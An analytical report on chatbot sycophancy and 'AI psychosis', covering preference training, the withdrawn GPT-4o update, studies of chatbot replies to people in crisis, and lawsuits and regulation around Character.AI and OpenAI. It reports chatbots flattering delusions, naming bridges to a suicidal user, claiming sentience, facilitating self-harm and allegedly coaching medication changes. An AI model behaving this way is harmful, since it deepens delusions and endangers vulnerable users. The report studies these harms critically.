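After a language model learns to predict text, developers have people compare or rate its replies and train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, point out that people often prefer a validating reply to a neutral or corrective one. Suppose a user writes that his colleagues are plotting against him, and raters choose between a reply asking what he has seen and one praising his instincts. If they choose the praise even slightly more often over many thousands of such comparisons, the model will learn to agree with users, even if nobody intends it. Researchers knew of this tendency before ChatGPT's troubles. According to the history in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

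In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company admitted that the update was "overly flattering or agreeable", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that "it glazes too much". OpenAI's explanation, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, is about as direct a confirmation of the mechanism as an outsider could expect. Withdrawing the update removed only an extreme version of the behaviour. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy in their participants' later chats with GPT-5.

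Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, cite preliminary evidence that sycophantic replies make people more certain of their beliefs, and other work suggesting that models agree more readily with users who sound certain. Together, these findings suggest a loop in which the model's agreement and the user's certainty reinforce each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, give a similar account and add that people who are already ill or isolated may be at greater risk.

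Memory can carry the loop from one conversation to the next. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and extended it in April 2025. Without memory, the model has no record of earlier chats. With it, the model can draw on earlier claims when it composes a reply. In the exchanges Futurism obtained, the names of friends and relatives resurfaced in stories about trafficking rings and Egyptian deities. A user can mistake this repetition of earlier conversations for independent confirmation. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe a study of real logs that supports this. It found that users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, that the chatbot had a longer-lasting influence on users, and that delusions persisted mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier statements.

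In 2025, Harrison Dupré told the mental health podcast Depresh Mode that she knew of cases going back to 2023, but that they became more severe after the memory change in April 2025. She said she had no figures. The flattering update came out in the same month, so her cases cannot separate the effects of the two changes. She also said that her team always asks people about that date, which might encourage them to see it as a turning point.

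The second June article connects these stories to a Stanford study, led by Jared Moore, of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. The researchers wrote to commercial therapy chatbots and the model behind ChatGPT as a patient might, and judged the replies against accepted standards of good therapy. In one test, the supposed patient had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York. ChatGPT sympathised about the job and named three bridges. When another claimed to be dead, a delusion known as Cotard's syndrome, ChatGPT called the experience "really overwhelming" and offered a safe space to explore it. None of the chatbots consistently distinguished delusion from reality. In a later summary that also covers its work on the 19 users' logs, the Stanford team reports running tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots.

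The distress was invented, as with the decoy accounts on Character.AI, so the study cannot show how such replies affect real patients. But it does show that the failures can occur without a disturbed user influencing the chatbot for weeks.

### "The perfect customer"

In its first article, Futurism asked why OpenAI had not dealt with the problem. It answered that AI companies compete on user numbers and engagement, so a person who messages ChatGPT compulsively during a crisis is, "in many ways", "the perfect customer". Vasan agreed that the incentive was to keep people online. In the second article, Moore said that longer use brings the company data and subscription fees and makes it harder for people to switch to a competitor.

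The evidence for this argument's three claims is uneven. It is well established that training favours pleasing replies. But a rater who picks the nicer of two answers isn't measuring how long people keep using the chatbot, so this alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to hold people's attention.

OpenAI's own account shows that it tracks use and growth. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from August 2025, the company said that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, but that it did look at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product was useful. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him to save the world will also come back every day. Harrison Dupré told Depresh Mode that many people in these spirals were paying subscribers or became so after running out of free messages. But a subscriber who pays a flat fee and writes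 all night is expensive to serve, so the heaviest users may not be the most profitable.

Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. This fits the engagement argument but doesn't prove it, because a user who is already attached will both invite such messages and stay longer.

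The most serious claim is that OpenAI tolerated harm for the sake of growth. The best evidence is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's November 2025 New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that in OpenAI's tests of the April update, users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released it even though staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it was too flattering. The reporters also described an October 2025 memo that set a target of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

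So OpenAI put a measure of return visits ahead of its own staff's doubts about flattery. That doesn't show that anyone there expected the update to worsen psychosis and accepted it, and the quick withdrawal counts in the company's favour. Its decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 is harder to excuse. OpenAI had replaced the model with GPT-5, which users found colder, and made GPT-4o available again when they protested. By then it had publicly admitted that GPT-4o could be too agreeable, and Futurism had sent it detailed questions about users in crisis. Harrison Dupré said on the podcast that the harmful features are "good for business", and this episode is her best example.

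The first June article was less fair in suggesting that OpenAI had what it needed to eliminate the problem "long ago". Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, write that nobody has yet established a fix for sycophancy in training, and that even carefully filtered data can produce it. However, OpenAI could have added reminders to take a break and better referrals to crisis services much earlier. OpenAI told Futurism in June 2025 that its models already encouraged users to seek help and that it had hired a psychiatrist. Harrison Dupré called the hiring reactive, given how long researchers had known that people attribute human qualities to chatbots. According to Undark, OpenAI later said that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

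### Did the chatbot cause it?

Futurism itself raised this question in its first article, asking whether obsession with ChatGPT was causing people's breakdowns or resulting from them. It answered that the truth was probably "somewhere in between". Girgis compared the chatbot to wind on a "psychotic fire". Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, similarly told Scientific American that AI can set off the decline but does not create the biological conditions for it.

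In many of the cases, prior illness makes it harder to judge whether the chatbot caused harm, but does not rule it out. Alex Taylor, a Florida man with a severe lifelong illness, came to believe in a conscious being inside ChatGPT, and police shot and killed him in 2025. His father told Harrison Dupré that Alex had recovered from an earlier crisis and was not suicidal when this one began. But psychosis also comes and goes without chatbots, and a family's account of one person cannot show what would otherwise have happened. Even the first published clinical case of new psychosis linked to a chatbot is ambiguous, because the patient had both gone back to the chatbot and stopped antipsychotic medication before relapsing.

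The people who come forward are also a selected group. Futurism invited readers with an AI-related crisis to get in touch, and heavy users who came to no harm had no reason to write. The chat-log study has the same limitation. Its participants all reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so it had no comparison group. They classed more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic (their introduction gives more than 80), but their definition includes summarising what the user has said, which good therapists also do. These problems less easily explain how the chatbots responded to 69 messages expressing suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent.

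OpenAI has published the best-known estimate of scale. In October 2025 it reported that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

This is a count of people who show signs while using the product. It includes people whose illness began years before ChatGPT existed and some for whom the chatbot made no difference. It would miss anyone whose delusion did not show in the chat. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often psychosis begins or worsens among heavy users compared with similar people who don't use chatbots, which nobody has measured.

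For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013 percent) with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use had apparently made worse. For 17 of them it was a first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among the patients who had used chatbots harmlessly.

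That is weak support for the stories about healthy people, because 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. They also suggest that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's, but the comparison is weak. OpenAI's rate is five times higher and counts possible signs in a single week, while theirs covers more than three years and counts only cases in which a clinician happened to record the chatbot's involvement.

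Some researchers think the press has gone beyond the evidence. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* analysed 71 news articles about 36 crises and found that the articles concentrated on suicide and hospitalisation and often blamed the AI on limited evidence. Halassa suggests in *AI Psychosis?* that such coverage may teach people to interpret their distress as something AI did to them. That could well have shaped the accounts that reached Futurism after June 2025, but it is a poor explanation for the cases from 2023, which began before such coverage existed.

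### The papers of 2026

Harrison Dupré has since followed the research as it came out. Her *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026), published in June, covers the review by Augustin and colleagues. They propose an "amplification spiral" in which three chatbot habits combine: copying the user's way of writing, building content from the user's history and ideas, and validating instead of challenging. They illustrate the difference between the last two with a man who asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT was sycophantic when it agreed that the receipt needed analysis. It went further when it found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies, because this gave him new material for the delusion.

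The review contains no new data and states that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. Harrison Dupré's headline is bolder, but she says plainly in the article that the spiral is a hypothesis that still needs testing. She also passes on the review's advice that clinicians should ask about chatbot use when patients have unusual beliefs.

The gap between headline and research is larger in her October article. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on a synthesis of earlier work by Maurich Novelli and colleagues. The headline's claim that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms" is stronger than the paper's. Novelli and colleagues see the risk as AI amplifying existing vulnerabilities, not causing mental illness directly, and they accept that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term. The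 article's first sentence, that heavy use "can be linked to" severe outcomes, is closer to what they wrote.

Most of the cases date from the GPT-4o period, and newer models may behave differently. One simulation study, which Bergson and colleagues cite, found that GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and that GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. The study covered only five models, according to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026).

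General measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano showed little or no sycophancy on simple probes, such as a question with a false premise. The researchers concluded that the probes had become too easy. Pulipaka and colleagues used much harder ones. A simulated user pressed each of eight models over five messages, repeating demands or appealing to personal experience, and a separate model judged whether the model being tested gave way without good reason. The models tended to give way as the conversation went on.

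This shows that sycophancy has persisted after GPT-4o. It doesn't measure how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones that another model had already failed. When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, the replies became cold and dismissive. ChatGPT users had made similar complaints about GPT-5 when it was released.

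## Court defences and calls for regulation, 2024 to 2026

Families who blame a chatbot for a death have to persuade a court that someone is legally responsible for its reply, and who that can be depends on how the law classifies the reply. If another user supplied the content, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects the company that hosted it, leaving the family to sue the user. If the reply is protected speech, the First Amendment may block a claim against anyone. If it comes from a defective product, the family can sue the maker, and under strict product liability does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The family may also be able to sue suppliers of important components.

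### Section 230 and the company's own words

Section 230 suits a forum or a social network, where users write the posts and the company displays them. It fits a chatbot less well because the company's own model writes the replies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Anderson of the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that the law does not apply to wrongful death suits over ChatGPT "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". Character.AI might have had a better argument, since its users invented the characters. Section 230 could plausibly cover a profile that a user wrote, but it is much harder to apply to a conversation that the company's model wrote.

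Character.AI did not explicitly cite Section 230 when it asked a court to dismiss the first of these cases, according to Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*. In mid-October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that nobody had yet invoked it in the chatbot cases. The report came out six weeks before OpenAI set out its defence in its best-known case, so it doesn't rule out a later attempt. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told the outlet that Section 230 had still influenced the debate, because decades of rulings had encouraged courts to treat everything online "as if it were speech".

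### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its co-defendants. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In January 2025 the company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) describes the company's main arguments.

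The company argued that the First Amendment bars lawsuits over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to a suicide. It cited earlier suits that had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on Dungeons and Dragons, Courthouse News reported, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference". The company, which months earlier had blamed a user for the grooming characters that Futurism found, also invoked its users' rights. It argued that if Garcia won, it would have to change how its characters talked, and millions of people would lose conversations that they had a right to receive. Finally, it argued that product liability law does not cover a service or the ideas it conveys.

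Judge Anne Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss in May 2025. Her order is among the exhibits to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), which Garcia gave to a Senate subcommittee that September. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell Setzer's death.

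Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the characters' output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". The company's lawyers had compared Character.AI with video games and social media, both of which have some First Amendment protection, without explaining what made them alike. Conway thought the test was whether the output was expressive. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made a choice about expression when a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. For the moment, Character.AI's output seemed to her more like those automated decisions.

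Several accounts overstate the ruling. Garcia told the senators that the court had "so far rejected" the company's First Amendment arguments, but Conway had accepted one and left the central one undecided. Futurism reported that the ruling rested on a distinction between words and speech, "which hinges on intent", but Conway had agreed with the company that the intent requirement Garcia proposed belongs to a separate test for conduct. The law professor Eric Goldman criticised Conway for finding "no speech here", though she made no such finding. He was more accurate when he suggested, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that her words "at this stage" were an invitation for the defence to try again later.

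Conway's decision on product liability was also limited. Courts had split on whether social media platforms are products, and she treated Character.AI as one only where a claim arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could challenge the lack of age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms built into the characters, such as saying "Uhm" or appearing to type. Conway reasoned that these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She relied partly on a Florida court that had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver.

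The negligence, failure-to-warn and deceptive-practices claims also survived. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and that in any case the conduct was directed at Sewell, not Garcia, who had not been present. Futurism gave a different reason, suggesting that such a claim is difficult when the person who suffered the distress has died.

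### Google, the founders and the settlement

Google had denied any connection with Character.AI, but Conway let Garcia pursue claims against Google on two theories. The first was that Google was liable as the maker of a component of the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and the computing power without which the app could not exist. Publishing technology that Character.AI later imitated would not have been enough. The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the harm, which requires actual knowledge of it. Garcia pointed to warnings by Google researchers about LaMDA, the chatbot model that Character.AI's founders had built at Google.

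Goldman objected that Google might have believed that later changes had fixed those problems, and a judge could not consider such evidence so early. He also feared that the component theory would make any company that licenses a model liable for whatever another developer builds with it, which would seriously deter companies from sharing models. However, as Conway stated the law, a component supplier is liable only if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective and caused the harm. A company that only sells access to a sound model might meet neither condition.

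The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. Garcia's lawyers answered that Noam Shazeer had been chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder, and controlled the company so completely that its dealings in Florida were his own. Conway gave them 90 days to gather evidence. When Shazeer renewed his motion in August 2025, his lawyers denied that Google's safety policies had anything to do with his leaving. They added that even founding a company "to bypass another company's safety protocols" would not justify setting aside the legal separation between company and owner. That may be sound corporate law, since companies exist partly to limit their owners' liability, but it would have left only the company to answer for decisions Shazeer had made.

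Character.AI sought permission to appeal immediately against the May ruling. FIRE, a free speech organisation that supported the request, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled before trial. Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a filing of 7 January 2026 covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

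### Speech or design

The case for protecting chatbot output can rest on the rights of the people who receive it, rather than on any rights of the chatbot. In a brief quoted by the National Constitution Center, Character.AI's lawyers argued that people have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Bloomberg Government that if output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders, or forbid them to recognise interracial marriage.

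Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution added that literature, like chatbots, can manipulate emotions. "Romeo and Juliet" romanticises teenage suicide, and he did not want juries finding such a portrayal unreasonable because of how a tiny fraction of the audience reacts. Goldman cited an Illinois ruling that rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive, partly on the grounds that speech is still protected when it is effective.

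Garcia's lawyers replied that the chatbot's output consists of "probabilistic computations" and that listeners' rights depend on a human speaker, whom the company had not identified, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported her by analogy to copyright, which does not protect works without a human author. Matthew Bergman, another of her lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that once its makers set some rough parameters, a chatbot is "on its own".

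This reply is too broad, because if statistical text is never speech, a chatbot's explanation of an election has no protection either, which is Branum's fear. Franks argued more narrowly that output can be speech and still fall outside the First Amendment's protection, as threats and incitement do. Families could then sue over a conversation that sexually exploits a child without giving the state control over everything else a chatbot produces. They would still have to show that the messages fell into one of those exceptions, which would be difficult if the chatbot was merely flattering and always available.

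The company based its defence on listeners' right to receive speech, which let it avoid saying who was speaking. Goldman, who broadly favours the defence, observed that the company could then still deny being the publisher if someone sued it for defamation. He was also uncomfortable with invoking this right when the listener had allegedly been addicted to the speech and harmed by it.

The plaintiffs also answer that they are challenging the app's design. Goldman calls the distinction between design and speech "illusory", because nobody can describe a defect without describing what the app does, and because design choices are expressive. His argument is persuasive about the characters' mannerisms, since a court that forbade a character to stammer or claim to be human would be editing dialogue. But a company could add a missing button for reporting abuse without changing any conversation, so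 his argument is less persuasive there.

Goldman argued that the absence of age checks cannot be a defect because the government cannot require them online, at least "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling did not concern chatbots, but it means the government can require age checks on some websites.

### The suits against OpenAI

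In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied in a November filing that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. If that count is right, it shows that a safeguard often worked, but it also suggests that ChatGPT kept talking to a boy in obvious danger.

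OpenAI also blamed the way Adam had used the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company was "amazingly" arguing that Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reported. A clause in the terms of use doesn't protect anyone unless the company enforces it through the product, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that an unhappy teenager would confide in a chatbot. Users still have some responsibility for how they use a tool, and a company cannot prevent every misuse.

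The defence is even weaker when the injured person was not the user. In April 2026, as Courthouse News reported, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of two related suits over the deaths of a man named Soelberg and his mother, whom he had killed. OpenAI had argued that the case should give way to a parallel one in state court. The dispute was procedural, so the ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT's output is speech or a product.

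Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide*, reported that more than two dozen lawsuits over harm linked to extensive ChatGPT use had been filed by July 2026. Her article covers one filed in California by the family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama who died by suicide in June 2025. Madison had started using ChatGPT for emails and expenses six months before her death. Her family alleges that ChatGPT fed her grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her to die, and that GPT-4o, the model she used, was a defective product. OpenAI did not reply to Harrison Dupré's request for comment.

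In October 2026 the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death from a seizure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that Wan had lived with epilepsy since childhood and thought of ChatGPT as a friend. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. Her family alleges that ChatGPT guided her in reducing her epilepsy medication. In an exchange about an antidepressant, it had assured her that some doctors tacitly accept patients changing their own doses. It called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard. The headline states the coaching as fact, but no court has yet tested the claim that the coaching caused her death.

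Wan's case would be a hard test of Conway's distinction, although Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Madison's family can point to OpenAI's admission that the model was excessively flattering. Bad medical advice looks more like content, and the publisher of a book with the same advice would have a good First Amendment defence. Wan's family would probably do better to focus on the design of a system that agreed with a sick user thousands of times about decisions that belonged with her doctor.

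### Who asked for what

Harrison Dupré has described the AI industry as "effectively self-regulated". Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who reviewed cases of delusion for Futurism, called for companies to be liable when their products cause harm. Garcia, addressing the Senate, asked Congress to preserve state product liability and consumer protection law, ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, and require age checks, safety tests and crisis procedures. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data. She said she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character.AI had claimed they were trade secrets.

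Garcia also asked Congress to establish that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI. Congress can create a right to sue, but the courts decide what the Constitution protects. The same limit applies to the AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. If Congress passed it, companies could no longer argue that a chatbot is a service, but they could still argue that its output is speech.

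The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Character.AI in December 2024. In the summer of 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general warned large technology companies that it would hold them accountable for knowingly harming minors. That September, the FTC began an inquiry into how chatbot makers limit harm to children. In October, California adopted a law requiring chatbot operators to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit sexually explicit material shown to minors. Garcia's written statement cites the test by ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative and a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, but not Futurism's investigations.

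Age checks put users' privacy at risk. A reliable check may require a selfie or an identity document from adults as well as children, and the sale of Character.AI showed how easily users' data can pass to a new owner. Without reliable checks, though, every rule that protects minors depends on the birth date a child chooses to type. Parental access is harder to justify as a general rule because some teenagers may be telling a chatbot about trouble at home, but the argument for it is much stronger after a child has died.

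Free speech advocates have less reason to object to a crisis procedure than to rules about what a chatbot may discuss. Branum's warning about political control applies mainly to rules about content. Bergman told Bloomberg Government that he found it repugnant to claim that the Constitution entitles children to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". A rule limited to sexual grooming of children would not restrict political or literary conversations, though lawmakers would have to define the boundary carefully.

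Companies may also face different rules in every state. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which Goldman thought might reduce the industry's legal risk, depending on its wording. The Senate voted to remove the moratorium that July. Unlike the Republicans who proposed it, Garcia asked Congress to protect state liability law. All her claims arose under Florida law, so a broad moratorium could have left families like hers with no grounds to sue unless Congress created a federal claim.
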